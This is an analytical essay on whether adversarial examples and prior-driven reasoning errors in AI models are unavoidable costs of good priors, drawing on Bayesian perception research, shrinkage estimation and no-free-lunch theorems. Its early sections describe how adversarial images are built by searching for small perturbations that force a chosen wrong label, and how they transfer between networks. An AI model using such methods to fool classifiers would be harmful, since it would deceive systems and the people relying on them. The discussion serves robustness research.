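# Are adversarial vulnerabilities in capable models the price of good priors?

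## The question, the argument and its terms

Adversarial vulnerability is the tendency of an AI model that performs well on ordinary inputs to fail on inputs that someone has altered to mislead it. Models also fail on unaltered inputs that break a familiar pattern, and an explanation from perceptual science might cover both kinds of failure. On one influential account, many human illusions are the best guesses an observer could make from weak evidence and sound expectations about the world. An observer without those expectations would avoid the illusions but see less accurately the rest of the time. If AI models err for the same reason, their vulnerabilities are worth accepting, and removing them will do harm elsewhere. If they err for some other reason, better training or better questions might remove the errors with little harm.

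Three failures show the range of errors in dispute. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, changed photographs so slightly that a person could hardly see the difference, but a classifier that had labelled the originals correctly labelled the altered ones "ostrich". Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Language Models are Biased*, showed five leading models pictures of dogs and other mammals with a fifth leg, and the models almost never counted five. *The Model Says Walk* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes how a social media user asked four chat assistants in February 2026 whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. All four recommended walking, which would leave the car at home.

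### Priors, evidence and illusions

A prior is what a system takes to be likely before it sees the evidence at hand, in the form of a probability distribution. The likelihood is how probable that evidence would be under each possible state of the world. Bayes' rule combines them into the posterior, the probabilities that result once the evidence is in:

P(state | evidence) = P(evidence | state) × P(state) / P(evidence)

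The denominator only rescales the results so that they add up to one.

Geisler and Kersten (2002), in *Illusions, perception and Bayes*, illustrate the problem with a shape. A circle that leans away from the viewer can cast exactly the same image on the retina as an upright ellipse. The likelihood can't distinguish the two, so the viewer has to rely on the prior. Suppose that leaning circles are much more common. A viewer who always reports a circle will then be right most of the time but wrong whenever the shape is an ellipse, and better use of the same image would not prevent those errors.

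Geisler and Kersten also describe an "ideal observer", a theoretical device that weights the posterior by how serious each kind of mistake would be before it picks an interpretation. When all mistakes are equally serious, such an observer is Bayes-optimal, meaning it has the lowest possible average error given the true probabilities. An observer that applies Bayes' rule flawlessly to a prior that misdescribes the world will do worse than it could have with an accurate prior.

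An illusion is a systematic difference between what most observers perceive and what is there. Under this definition, an illusion might come from a sound prior or from some limitation of the eye.

A prior-driven error is a wrong answer that matches what is usually true, given despite evidence to the contrary. Vo and colleagues measure such errors with a "bias rate", the share of a model's answers that match the well-known fact about a subject when the picture contradicts it. The viewer who takes an ellipse for a circle makes a somewhat different mistake, because nothing in the image contradicts that reading. In a sharp photograph of a five-legged dog, all five legs are visible, and a four-legged dog would hardly ever produce such a picture, so for a good observer the likelihood should overwhelm even a very strong prior. In the strict sense, the price of a prior is error on unusual inputs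 that nobody can remove, with the same evidence, without raising average error. A wrong answer can therefore follow expectation without being part of that price. Much of the dispute is about how many of the models' errors meet the strict definition.

### Why an inductive bias need not be a good prior

Countless rules fit any finite set of training examples equally well but disagree about new cases. Inductive bias is whatever makes a model prefer one of those rules to the others. Gordon and desJardins quote Mitchell's 1980 definition of bias as any basis for choosing between generalisations other than "strict consistency with the instances". The definition does not require the preference to be true of the world.

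*The Principles of Deep Learning Theory* (2021) interprets inductive biases in Bayesian terms, as assumptions about the desired function made before any observations arrive. An inductive bias then resembles a prior, but it is an expectation about how pixels map to labels, such as "prefer the simpler function", rather than about animals, such as "dogs have four legs". A model's "priors" can mean either kind of expectation, so the two are easy to confuse. Evidence that a model has good expectations about dogs is only weak evidence that it has good expectations about functions.

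The inductive bias of a neural network depends on many engineering choices. *The Relativity of Induction* (2020) lists the architecture, the starting weights, the optimisation algorithm, the point at which training stops, the regularisation (devices that discourage overcomplicated solutions) and the loss function (the measure of error that training reduces). The paper calls it "a complex craft" to make all of these reflect one's beliefs about the data. *The Technology of Outrage* (2024) gives a very simple example of a bias that doesn't suit the data. A learner that can only fit straight lines, y = Ax + B, will stay wrong about the curve y = x² however much data it receives.

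There is nonetheless a serious case that the biases of deep networks are mostly good ones. Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, attributes the networks' success on new data to a soft preference for simpler solutions among those that fit the training data. Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, tested the preference for simple functions by searching for the activation function (the small nonlinear step inside each unit of a network) that generalised best on a given dataset and comparing it with the standard choice. On image classification the search gained little, and when it started from the standard function it ended close to one already in wide use. On tabular data, and on tasks where the model must predict a number, the new functions did clearly better and produced more complex solutions. The usual bias was therefore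 nearly ideal for image classification but poor for these other tasks. Even the image result covers only accuracy on ordinary test images, and a bias that is excellent by that measure could still leave a model vulnerable to altered ones.

### The first adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly to make a model err, in a way that would not alter a person's answer. Szegedy and colleagues introduced the term in 2013. Given a classifier f, an image x with pixel values between 0 and 1, and a wrong label l, they searched for the smallest change r for which f(x + r) = l and x + r is still a valid image. An exact solution is hard to compute, so they approximated it with a standard numerical optimiser.

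They tried this on small networks that read handwritten digits, on AlexNet, a leading photograph classifier of the time, and on a network with about a billion parameters trained on YouTube images. For every network and every sample, they found an adversarial example that was hard to tell from the original by eye. For AlexNet, the average distortion over 64 photographs was about 0.0065. The direction of a change matters much more than its size. When the researchers added random noise so heavy that the digits were hardly readable, about half were still labeled correctly. When they used changes found by the search, which were roughly a sixteenth as large, the targeted networks mislabeled every digit.

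The more puzzling discovery was that the examples transferred. Images built against one network also fooled others, including networks trained on entirely separate data. The strength of the effect varied widely. In the digit experiments, images built against one linear classifier caused 87.1% errors in another, while images built against a network with two hidden layers caused only 6.6% errors in a larger network of the same design. Stronger random noise caused no errors in that larger network, so even 6.6% is a real effect, and it is very unlikely to be an accident of one training run.

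*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) points out that linear classifiers are also vulnerable to adversarial examples, though many readers thought the flaw was peculiar to deep networks. For some years, the common view was that networks had overfitted, meaning they had learned accidental noise in their training data. In *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction*, Buckner (2020) describes how later experiments cast doubt on that view and raised the possibility that the networks were picking up something useful.

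### The argument in four premises

The comparison with human illusions is almost as old as the discovery. Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning*, observe that illusions often exploit mechanisms that generally improve perception and that fail when an input differs from natural ones. On one explanation of adversarial examples, they add, the same thing happens in machines. Stated in full, the argument runs:

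1. A prior that lowers average error must cause errors on some inputs.
2. Many human illusions are errors of this kind.
3. The adversarial and reasoning errors of AI models are also of this kind.
4. Nobody can therefore remove those errors without losing more than they gain.

A counterexample to premise 1 would be a prior that, given the same evidence, improves average performance without worsening it on any input. The example of the circle and the ellipse shows why such a prior is hard to find when two states of the world look alike. When the evidence settles the matter, the premise hardly applies, because a sound prior should not change the answer.

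Premise 2 is a claim about people, so measurements of people and their surroundings could refute it. Weiss, Simoncelli and Adelson (2002), in *Motion illusions as optimal percepts*, built an ideal observer that assumes visual measurements are noisy and slow motion is more common than fast. It reproduced a wide variety of human errors about speed and direction. The researchers concede that they have no direct evidence for either assumption. If slow motion turned out not to be more common, or if some quirk of the nervous system predicted the same errors more accurately, this example would no longer support the premise. Because the premise is worded with "many", it would still hold if a few examples failed, but not if most did.

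The argument depends mostly on premise 3, and several kinds of observation would count against it. One is an error that does not match any usual answer. For example, the classifier labeled arbitrary photographs "ostrich" because the experimenters searched for inputs that would produce that label, not because photographs are likely to show ostriches. A defender of the premise can reply that the relevant expectations concern patterns too fine for people to notice. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) showed that standard image datasets contain many non-robust features, which are patterns that predict the label but that a tiny change to the input can reverse. A model that relies on them is following the statistics of its data, much as the viewer of the ellipse does. Buckner doubts that this settles the question, because some of these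 patterns may be artifacts of deep learning that, like a lens flare, can be useful for prediction without belonging to the objects in the picture.

For classifiers, the claim that these errors come with being optimal can also be tested mathematically. According to *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024), a Bayes-optimal classifier has no adversarial examples if the data cover every possible input, but may have them if the data leave part of the input space empty. Errors on inputs that the data cover well would therefore count against the claim, because they would show that the model had fallen short of the optimum. For reasoning errors, the evidence against it would be that a model has the right knowledge and does not apply it. Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, studied cases where language models had gone along with an impossible task, and found that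 the models could often supply the missing common sense once the original framing was removed.

Premise 4 reads like a conclusion from the other three premises, but they are not enough to establish it. Even an error that does result from a good prior goes away when better evidence arrives, as it does when the viewer walks around the ellipse. The premise would also be false if a change in training or prompting removed the errors without reducing accuracy on ordinary inputs. *A Notion of Uniqueness for the Adversarial Bayes Classifier* (2024) gives examples of classifiers that are equally good under attack but differ in ordinary accuracy, so choosing carefully among them might reduce the trade-off. Wu and colleagues report that prompting alone closed much of the gap in their tests. However, such results need to be checked for new errors elsewhere. When Li and colleagues also asked models matched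 questions without the hidden obstacle, most of the prompts that had looked effective no longer did. This is because a model can score well on the original questions simply by favouring the cautious option, which only replaces one prior with another.

### Rival explanations

The most familiar alternative explanation is faulty training, which traces the errors to a defect in a model's design or learned weights. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) uses the term "adversarial bugs" for examples that exploit blind spots of one particular set of weights and make no direct use of non-robust features. Szegedy and colleagues observed that adversarial examples transfer between networks, which suggests that such bugs cannot explain all of them, though networks trained in similar ways could also share a defect.

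A geometric explanation starts from the very large number of dimensions in an input such as an image, where each pixel value counts as one. *Are adversarial examples inevitable?* (2018) derives bounds on how often adversarial examples must occur, whatever the shape of the boundary between classes. The reasoning is that in such spaces, most points in a region that fills no more than half the space lie close to its edge, so a small change moves them across it. *Adversarial Spheres* (2018) suggests that this geometry, combined with a low but non-zero error rate, would put most correctly classified inputs close to a mistake. If this is right, some errors may be impossible to remove for reasons unrelated to priors, and premise 4 could be partly true even if premise 3 is false.

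The remaining rival account reverses the argument by attributing models' errors to the lack of a good prior that people have. Szegedy and colleagues gave this account in the original report on adversarial examples. A tiny change to an image does not normally change what the image shows, so it is reasonable in vision to assume smoothness, meaning that near-identical images get the same label. Their main result was that deep networks do not satisfy this assumption. On this account, the remedy for adversarial examples is a better prior, and premise 1 does not imply that acquiring one must make a model worse on average.

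## Why a prior that helps on average hurts on unusual inputs

Premise 1 is that a prior that lowers average error must cause errors on some inputs. This is easiest to check when we are estimating a single number, because we can then calculate the whole trade-off.

### One number, measured once

Suppose that a quantity t follows a normal distribution (a bell curve) with mean 0 and variance P (the average squared distance from the mean). An instrument returns a measurement m = t + e, where the noise e is also normal, with mean 0 and variance N. Someone who knows P and N can estimate t by multiplying m by a weight w between 0 and 1. A weight of 1 leaves the measurement unchanged, and a lower weight pulls the estimate toward 0, where the prior probability is concentrated.

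The estimate w × m misses t by w × e − (1 − w) × t. Because the noise is unrelated to t, squaring this and averaging gives

average squared error = w²N + (1 − w)²P

The first term is the error from noise that remains in the estimate, and the second is the error from pulling real values toward 0. The sum is smallest when w = P/(P + N), where it equals PN/(P + N). The posterior mean from Bayes' rule is the same estimate, so no other estimate based on the measurement does better on average.

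With P = N = 1, the best weight is one half. Average squared error is then 0.5, compared with 1 for the measurement alone. For one particular value of t, averaging over the noise only, the formula becomes

squared error at t = 1/4 + t²/4

The error is 0.25 when t is 0, but it exceeds 1 once t is more than about 1.73 from 0. About 8% of values are that far out, and for those the observer would have done better without the prior. The error has no upper limit, and an adversary who can choose t can raise it to 4.25 by setting t to 4.

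With a much better instrument, N = 0.01, the best weight rises to 0.99. The error at t = 4 is then about 0.0114, compared with 0.01 for the measurement alone, so the prior adds only about 0.0014 to the error there, down from 3.25. The adversary would have to choose a t of about 208 to cause an error of 4.25 again. But the prior is also nearly useless now, since it lowers average error only from 0.01 to 0.0099.

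This condition matters for AI models because adversarial images are usually clear. People recognize them easily, so the pixels must contain strong evidence for the right answer. A model that fails on such an image may be extracting too little of that evidence or giving its prior too much weight. In either case, making better use of the same pixels would remove the error.

### An apparent exception

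A theorem by Charles Stein and Willard James seems to contradict premise 1. It applies to three or more quantities, each measured once. Shrinking all the measurements toward a common point, by an amount estimated from the data, gives a lower expected total squared error than using the raw measurements, whatever the true values are.

The textbook chapter *Empirical Bayes and the James–Stein Estimator* reports a simulation with ten true values, nine between −0.81 and 1.89 and the tenth at 4. Over a thousand runs, the James–Stein rule cut total error from 10.12 to 8.13 and improved the estimates of all nine ordinary values, but it raised the error for the outlying value from 1.08 to 2.04. Premise 1 is therefore false if an "input" means the whole group and success means a low total error, but the trade-off still appears in the individual values.

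In *The Future of Indirect Evidence*, Efron (2010) calls this the "Clemente problem", after the baseball player Roberto Clemente. Early in the 1970 season, Clemente had 18 hits in 45 attempts, an average of .400. Shrinking this toward the average of 18 players gave a prediction of .294, and Clemente went on to hit .346. Across all 18 players, the shrunken predictions had less than a third of the squared error of the raw averages. The simulation is better evidence of a cost than Clemente's case, because shrinkage did not make even his prediction worse. The raw average missed his later record by .054 and the shrunken one by .052.

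### Lowest average error and lowest worst-case error

Using the measurement alone as the estimate gives the same expected error at every value of t. Koenker and Gu (2026) point out in *A Note on Robustifying Empirical Bayes* that no rule has a lower worst-case error. Halving the measurement gives the lowest average error in the example with P = N = 1, but its worst-case error is unlimited.

As a compromise, Hodges and Lehmann proposed in 1952 choosing the rule with the lowest average error among those whose worst-case error stays under a chosen ceiling. Koenker and Gu compute such rules and compare them with a simpler, related rule that shrinks ordinary measurements in the usual proportion but never moves any measurement by more than a fixed amount. The table shows the results for the example when that amount is 1.

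| Rule (P = N = 1) | Average squared error | At t = 0 | At t = 4 | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measurement alone | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Half the measurement | 0.50 | 0.25 | 4.25 | unlimited |
| Half, but moved by at most 1 | 0.53 | 0.28 | 1.97 | 2 |

The limit adds less than 0.03 to the average error and removes more than half of the error at t = 4. The baseball data show a similar tradeoff. According to *Empirical Bayes and the James–Stein Estimator*, a rule that keeps each prediction within .066 of the player's observed average would have predicted .334 for Clemente and given up only about 10% of the overall advantage of shrinkage.

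The price of a prior can now be defined exactly. Take the rule with the lowest average error under the true probabilities. Its price at a given input is the amount, if any, by which its error there exceeds the error from using the same evidence without a prior. In the normal example this is

price at t = (N/(P + N))² × (t² − 2P − N)

wherever the result is positive. Only one rule has the lowest average error here, so any rule that reduces the price must raise the average. But the table shows that the rise can be very small. This is a problem for premise 4, which needs the cure to cost more than it gains.

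The slow-motion prior seems to involve a similar trade-off, since the review *Learning what to expect (in visual perception)* attributes both motion illusions and better average performance on natural scenes to it. Classifiers choose between labels instead of estimating a number, and whether the best classifier faces a comparable trade-off depends on further theorems about the data.

### What the no-free-lunch theorems prove

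People sometimes defend premise 1 with a much more general result. The no-free-lunch theorems, which David Wolpert and others proved in the 1990s, concern every possible way of learning from data. Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, illustrate them with someone who predicts on each of three mornings whether a bowl of oatmeal will be tasty, knowing only how the earlier mornings turned out. There are eight possible histories. Any prediction rule makes no mistakes in one of them, one mistake in three, two mistakes in another three, and three mistakes in the last. Averaged over the eight histories, every rule is therefore wrong half the time, even one that always expects the opposite of what has happened so far.

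*Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) proves a general version by counting. In its example, a function takes whole numbers from 0 to 18 and returns numbers in the same range. It returns 4 for 4, 8 for 8 and 11 for 11. About 288 quintillion functions fit these three observations, and they split equally among the 19 possible answers for 0. The data alone give no reason to prefer any answer, including 0, which most people would guess. A learner that does better than chance must therefore start with an inductive bias. Experience with earlier problems does not remove this requirement, because predicting the next problem from the earlier ones is itself a learning problem, and the same count applies to it.

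The equal average depends on giving every possible world the same weight. Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, says that the theorems do not advocate this weighting, and that a method's success depends on how well it fits the problems it meets. Sterkenburg and Grünwald go further and argue that equal weighting amounts to assuming that learning is impossible, since the past then carries no information about the future. They defend a weaker claim that doesn't need this assumption, which is that any method that works from data alone does badly in some situation where another method does well.

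Neither version shows that any particular error is unavoidable. The theorems concern a tradeoff between possible worlds, whereas the question here is whether a prior that helps on some inputs must hurt on others in the same world. Suppose engineers found a training method that made classifiers resist altered photographs without losing accuracy on ordinary ones. The original theorems imply that this method must do worse than the old one in some other possible worlds. But those could all be worlds in which labels have nothing to do with what a picture shows, so the lost accuracy wouldn't matter to anyone.

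Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, likewise distinguish learning problems on which a method generalises poorly from adversarial inputs on which a trained model fails. They also give evidence that real data are very unlike the average over all possible problems that the theorems describe. Using trained networks, they compressed the labels of standard image datasets, and of most of the tabular datasets they tried, to well below the length that random labels would need. Real problems share much of their structure, so a learner biased toward that structure can do well on many of them.

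### Errors that look like the price of a prior

An observer's answer can lean toward what is usual because the observer weights a correct prior correctly, has a prior that is wrong for the world, or gives a correct prior the wrong weight. The normal example shows how much it matters which of these is the cause.

If the noise variance is 1 and the observer believes that P is also 1 when it is really 4, the observer's prior is wrong. The observer halves every measurement and has an average error of 1.25, which is worse than using no prior. With the correct weight of 0.8, the average error falls to 0.8, and the error at t = 4 falls from 4.25 to 1.28. Correcting the prior makes estimates less accurate for values within about 1.36 of 0, but it lowers the average error, so the error it removes at t = 4 was not a necessary result of using a good prior.

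A prior can also have the wrong shape even when its width is right. Pericchi and Pérez (2025), in *Limiting the Shrinkage for the Exceptional by Objective Robust Bayesian Analysis*, trace the Clemente problem partly to the normal prior, which pulls every player toward the average by the same proportion, however exceptional the player's record. Widening the prior does not solve this, because it weakens the pull on everyone. They recommend priors with heavier tails, which give extreme values more probability. Under one such prior, the Cauchy distribution, the pull fades as a measurement gets further from the average. On the baseball data, heavy-tailed priors shrank the extreme players' estimates less and also reduced total prediction error by up to 7%. Eighteen players are too few to settle how batting talent is distributed, but the result shows that shrinking exceptional cases less need not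 increase total error when the original prior was a poor fit.

In the remaining case, the prior is correct but has the wrong weight. Let P be 1 and let the measurement be precise, with N = 0.01, but suppose the observer halves the measurement, as if the noise were a hundred times greater. The error at t = 4 is then about 4.0, almost the same as the 4.25 that a well-calibrated observer has when the evidence is weak. The wrong answer alone isn't enough to tell the two observers apart. But the observer with the precise measurement could remove nearly all of this error by using the correct weight, which would also cut average error about twenty-five-fold.

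A model whose estimates are pulled toward the middle of the range may be weighing a prior against the evidence, or it may just have a habit of answering near some fixed value. One way to tell is to make the evidence worse and check whether the model gives the prior more weight, as it should. Ma, Wang and Fountas (2025) did this with nine language models in *Emergent Bayesian Behaviour and Optimal Cue Combination in LLMs*. The models estimated lengths, positions, distances and durations, and the researchers fitted the answers with the same kind of weighted average as in the normal example. When the images were blurred, among other changes, capable models often adjusted the weight in the right direction. But accuracy did not guarantee good weighting. GPT-5 Mini was essentially perfect when it received the information as text, yet it combined text and images inefficiently.

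### When someone chooses the input

So far we have judged the prior against a world that produces inputs without regard to the observer. An adversary who always picks t = 4 makes 4 certain, so the old bell curve is the wrong prior. The right prior depends on how inputs reach the observer, and it can change even if the objects themselves don't. Norton, Acerbi and colleagues (2019) studied this problem in *Human online adaptation to changes in prior probability*, using an experiment in which people sorted stimuli by orientation into two categories while the probability of each category jumped from time to time. The ideal observer for this task has to keep estimating both the current probabilities and the time since they last changed.

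Trick questions have a similar effect. When a sentence looks odd, the most likely explanation is usually a mistake, so readers correct it. *Comprehenders' Error Correction Mechanisms Are Finely Calibrated to Language Production Statistics* examines sentences such as "The gift for the kids are hidden under the bed." Readers corrected the verb rather than the subject more often when the subject phrase was more probable as written. This works well for ordinary language, but the author of a trick question includes the odd detail on purpose. A reader who corrects it is applying a prior about honest mistakes where it does not hold.

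Often the observer cannot tell which situation it is in, so it must use one rule for both. Suppose that in the example with P = N = 1, an adversary supplies some share of the inputs and always picks 4 or −4. Halving the measurement still beats using it unchanged until that share reaches about 13%. But the rule that moves no measurement by more than 1 beats plain halving once about one input in eighty comes from the adversary. Koenker and Gu explain that the Hodges–Lehmann ceiling on worst-case error is exactly equivalent to assuming that a fixed fraction of inputs comes from whatever distribution would do the most damage. Such a defence replaces one prior with another, and whether it reduces average error depends on how common the adversaries are.

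Someone who alters a photograph usually changes the measurement and leaves the true value alone, since the picture still shows the same object. The adversary in these calculations instead picks an unusual true value. In the normal example, adding 2 to the measurement moves the raw estimate by 2 and the halved estimate by only 1, so a prior centred on ordinary values gives some protection against tampering. To explain adversarial examples as a side effect of a prior, a defender of premise 3 has to identify a different expectation that makes a correct observer more sensitive to tiny changes in the evidence.

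## Human illusions as the best guess from weak evidence

Premise 2 is that many human illusions are errors that a good prior makes unavoidable on some inputs. The most fully developed case for this comes from motion perception. When a moving pattern is faint, people tend to see it moving more slowly than it is, and sometimes in the wrong direction. Yair Weiss and colleagues derived both errors from one short calculation. Weiss later asked whether even the best possible classifier can be fooled.

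### Motion through a small opening

If you watch a long straight edge through a small hole, you can't see it slide along its own length. You can see only its movement at right angles to that length, so the same view fits infinitely many combinations of speed and direction. Vision scientists call this the aperture problem. It affects all human vision, because the nerve cells that first respond to motion each cover only a small patch of the image.

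Let Ix and Iy be the rates at which brightness changes across the image horizontally and vertically at some point, and let It be the rate at which it changes over time. If a pattern slides without getting lighter or darker, its velocity (vx, vy) satisfies

Ix·vx + Iy·vy + It = 0

This is one equation with two unknowns, so the velocities that satisfy it form a straight line. An edge at a different angle gives another line, and if both edges belong to the same object, the object's true velocity is where the lines cross.

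Weiss and colleagues then build in their two assumptions. To allow for noisy measurements, they treat the left-hand side as normally distributed around 0 with variance σ². Each line then becomes a blurred band, which is wider when contrast (the difference between light and dark) is low. They express the expectation of slow motion as a normal prior centred on zero velocity, with variance σp² in each direction. Multiplying the prior by the likelihoods from every point gives the posterior, which peaks at the velocity that minimises

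Σ(Ix·vx + Iy·vy + It)² + r(vx² + vy²), where r = σ²/σp²

The first part grows as the velocity departs from the measurements, and the second grows with speed. Setting the derivatives to zero gives a matrix equation, which amounts to this pair:

(ΣIx² + r)·vx + (ΣIxIy)·vy = −ΣIxIt

(ΣIxIy)·vx + (ΣIy² + r)·vy = −ΣIyIt

The only free parameter is r, the ratio of noise variance to prior variance.

The simplest case is a grating, a pattern of parallel light and dark stripes. If the stripes are vertical and drift sideways at speed v, then Iy is 0 and It is −Ix·v. Writing S for ΣIx², the equations reduce to

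perceived speed = v × S/(S + r)

Doubling the contrast doubles every brightness difference, so S grows with the square of contrast. With r = 1 and S = 4, the perceived speed is 0.8v. Halving the contrast reduces S to 1 and the perceived speed to 0.5v. The fraction S/(S + r) is the weight P/(P + N) from the example of one number measured once, with σp² as P and σ²/S as N. An observer who set r to 0 would be right about the grating's speed on average, but individual estimates would vary widely at low contrast.

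### What the model reproduces

The same prior can change the perceived direction of motion. A thin rhombus moving horizontally appears to move horizontally at high contrast but diagonally at low contrast. A fat rhombus appears to move horizontally at both contrasts.

In a thin, tilted rhombus, for example, the motion visible at one pair of sides might point 30° away from horizontal and at the other pair 50° away. With S = 100 for each pair and r = 1, the equations give a direction only 4° from horizontal. At a tenth of the contrast, S is 1 and the error is 36°. The two blurred bands are nearly parallel, so they overlap over a long stretch of possible velocities, and the prior favours the slow end of it. In a fat rhombus, the angles might be 0° and 80°. The bands then cross steeply, and the error at low contrast is only about 5°.

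Weiss and colleagues showed three people low-contrast rhombuses that ranged from thin to fat. As the shape widened, the perceived direction moved gradually toward the true one, and the model fitted this closely. They had chosen r to fit the data, but varying it over two orders of magnitude left the pattern intact, and no value of r makes the model more accurate about thin rhombuses than fat ones.

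They then turned to published experiments, many of them on plaids, which are pairs of superimposed gratings that people often see as one moving pattern. Earlier theories explained a plaid's perceived motion with a fixed rule, such as finding where the two lines cross or averaging the two visible motions. Neither rule fits all the data, because people's answers shift gradually from near the crossing point under some conditions to near the average under others. The slow-motion model reproduces this shift without switching rules. It also reproduces a bias toward the higher-contrast grating, which shrinks as overall contrast rises. In another experiment, people watched faint slanted lines move downward and usually reported upward motion, and the model predicts the same error.

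The agreement is mostly qualitative. Weiss and colleagues adjusted r by hand for each experiment, and two of the plaid comparisons use data from a single person. For plain gratings, the perceived slowing depends mainly on the ratio of the two contrasts being compared, which the simple model does not reproduce. A later version that used each person's perceived contrast instead of physical contrast fitted better. Weiss and colleagues had no direct evidence for the prior, but they suggested a further check. If r is a stable property of a person, those who most underestimate the speed of faint gratings should also make the largest errors about plaids.

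The model predicts that the illusion fades as contrast rises, because S grows and the likelihood outweighs the prior. In most of these experiments the illusion also faded for people at higher contrast, as it should if they are weighing a prior against evidence of varying quality.

### Inferring the prior from people's judgements

If a faint grating looks slow, the observer may have a strong prior or noisy measurements. Stocker and Simoncelli (2006), in *Noise characteristics and prior expectations in human visual speed perception*, separated the two by using the variability of people's judgements as well as their average. In their model, approximately,

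average error in perceived speed = slope of the logarithm of the prior × noise variance

The slope is negative wherever faster speeds are less probable. A slope of −2 with a noise variance of 0.09 gives an error of −0.18, and so does a slope of −0.5 with a noise variance of 0.36. But an observer with the second pair of values would make judgements that scatter twice as widely, so repeated trials can show which pair is correct.

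Five people judged which of two gratings moved faster, 80 times for each of 72 combinations of speed and contrast. The researchers estimated each person's prior from these judgments without assuming its overall shape. For all five people, the inferred prior was highest at the slowest speed tested and fell steadily as speed increased. A model with 18 parameters described each person's answers almost as well as 72 separately fitted curves with 144 parameters in total.

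The 2002 model's detailed assumptions, a normal prior and fixed noise, fitted significantly worse, and for one person hardly better than a coin toss. The inferred priors had much heavier tails than a normal curve, so they gave high speeds more probability. At the highest speeds, the slowing effect of low contrast was smaller, and for some people it disappeared. Heavy-tailed priors had a similar effect on the baseball predictions.

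These results show that people judge speed as if they expected slow motion. Premise 2 also requires that this expectation lower average error in the world people live in. Stocker and Simoncelli explain that this is hard to check because the relevant speed is that of images across the retina, which depends on how people move their eyes, heads and bodies as well as on how objects move.

### Priors chosen to fit the data

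Stocker and Simoncelli acknowledge that if faint, fast gratings had looked faster than clear ones, their model could have fitted that opposite result with a prior that rises at high speeds. Rahnev and Denison (2018) make the more general point, in *Suboptimality in perceptual decision making*, that once the likelihood and the penalties for mistakes are fixed, any decision rule is optimal under some prior. They cite Bowers and Davis for the complaint that researchers are too flexible about everything except the decision rule, and Jones and Love among other critics of the claim that people are optimal.

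The objection has less force against a particular prior. In the grating formula with S = 1, r = 1 fits a perceived speed of 0.5v and r = 0.25 fits 0.8v, but no positive r fits a speed above v. A normal prior centred on zero could therefore have failed to fit the data, and in its details it did. The theorem Rahnev and Denison cite also does not guarantee that the required prior will be plausible. But it does mean a good fit alone is weak evidence for premise 2. The evidence would be stronger if researchers measured the prior in the environment, or inferred it from one task and then used it to predict behaviour in another. Stocker and Simoncelli call for the second test but warn that it may be difficult, since both the prior and the noise probably depend on viewing conditions.

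*Population codes of prior knowledge learned through environmental regularities* states the usual assumption that a prior should match the statistics of the environment. One of its examples is the expectation that light comes from above, which affects how people see ambiguous shapes. The cognitive scientist Jacob Feldman has argued against such matching, because an observer knows the frequencies only from a limited sample, and a prior that copies the sample too closely will do badly on future cases. Someone who had seen a hundred dogs, all with four legs, and therefore gave three-legged dogs a probability of zero could never recognise one, because Bayes' rule multiplies the evidence by zero. On Feldman's view, a good prior should be simpler and more spread out than the observed frequencies. This doesn't contradict premise 2, which only requires the prior to lower average error, but it makes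 the premise harder to test, because a mismatch between people's priors and measured frequencies would not refute it.

Human priors also seem slow to change. Rahnev and Denison note that illusions persist when people know about them and even after thousands of trials. One explanation they report is that a lifetime of experience has fixed these priors, so they influence perception even in a laboratory where they do not apply. The experimenter chooses the speeds there, and an observer who quickly learned the new distribution would do better. The slow-motion illusion would then result from using a prior where it no longer holds, much as a reader might mistakenly correct a deliberately odd sentence.

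### Illusions that run away from the prior

Some illusions go in the opposite direction from what a simple Bayesian account predicts. People see a nearly vertical line as tilted further from vertical than it is. Vertical and horizontal edges are more common than slanted ones in natural images, so a prior that matched those frequencies should make the line look closer to vertical.

Wei and Stocker, in *Efficient coding provides a direct link between prior and likelihood*, explain this with the efficient coding hypothesis that the nervous system devotes more of its limited capacity to common stimuli. Suppose an internal scale for tilt has fine steps near vertical and coarser steps further out, with each step covering an equal share of the tilts a person meets. A line tilted by 5° might then have neighbouring steps at 4° and 7°. If noise leaves the observer unable to choose among the three,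 they are equally likely, because the spacing of the steps already accounts for the prior. The estimate with the lowest average squared error is their mean, about 5.3°, which is further from vertical than the line is.

In general, the prior pulls the estimate toward common values, while the uneven scale makes the likelihood lopsided and pushes the estimate toward rare ones. When the noise is small and the prior p(θ) rises or falls steadily across the range in question, the push is stronger, and the average error is roughly

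C × the slope of 1/p(θ)²

where C is a positive constant. Wherever p falls, 1/p² rises, so the estimate moves away from the peak.

This theory partly addresses the complaint about convenient priors, because Wei and Stocker based their prior on measurements of edges in photographs, and the same prior determines the shape of the likelihood. The theory predicts about 1.5 times as many neurons tuned to vertical and horizontal lines as to slanted ones, close to the ratio in recordings from monkeys and cats. It also predicts that noise in the picture, unlike noise in the nervous system, should pull estimates toward vertical and horizontal, and experiments have found this effect. *A Bayesian observer model constrained by Efficient coding can explain "anti-Bayesian" percepts* (Wei and Stocker, 2015) extended the account to how finely striped a pattern looks.

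This can explain only so much, because *Repulsion from the Prior* (2017) proves that a Bayesian observer cannot exaggerate every departure from the average. If it did, its estimates would vary more than the true values, which is impossible when the estimates are posterior means. In the example with P = N = 1, the true values have a variance of 1 and the best estimates have a variance of 0.5. The proof seems to conflict with Wei and Stocker's formula, which implies repulsion everywhere for a prior with a single peak. *Repulsion from the Prior* suggests that the formula may hold locally, near the peak, but fail in the tails. This seems likely, since Wei and Stocker derive the formula for a narrow likelihood, and an efficient code represents rare values so coarsely that the likelihood there is wide.

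The size–weight illusion is a harder case. When people lift two objects of equal weight, the smaller one feels heavier, although small objects are usually lighter. Rahnev and Denison list it among illusions that are hard to reconcile with theories of optimal perception. *Visual-haptic weight illusions are explained by efficient coding* offers an explanation based on the natural correlation between size and weight. *Attractive and Repulsive Perceptual Biases Naturally Emerge in Generative Adversarial Inference* (2025) also attributes biases both toward the middle of a range and away from common values to efficient encoding combined with Bayesian decoding.

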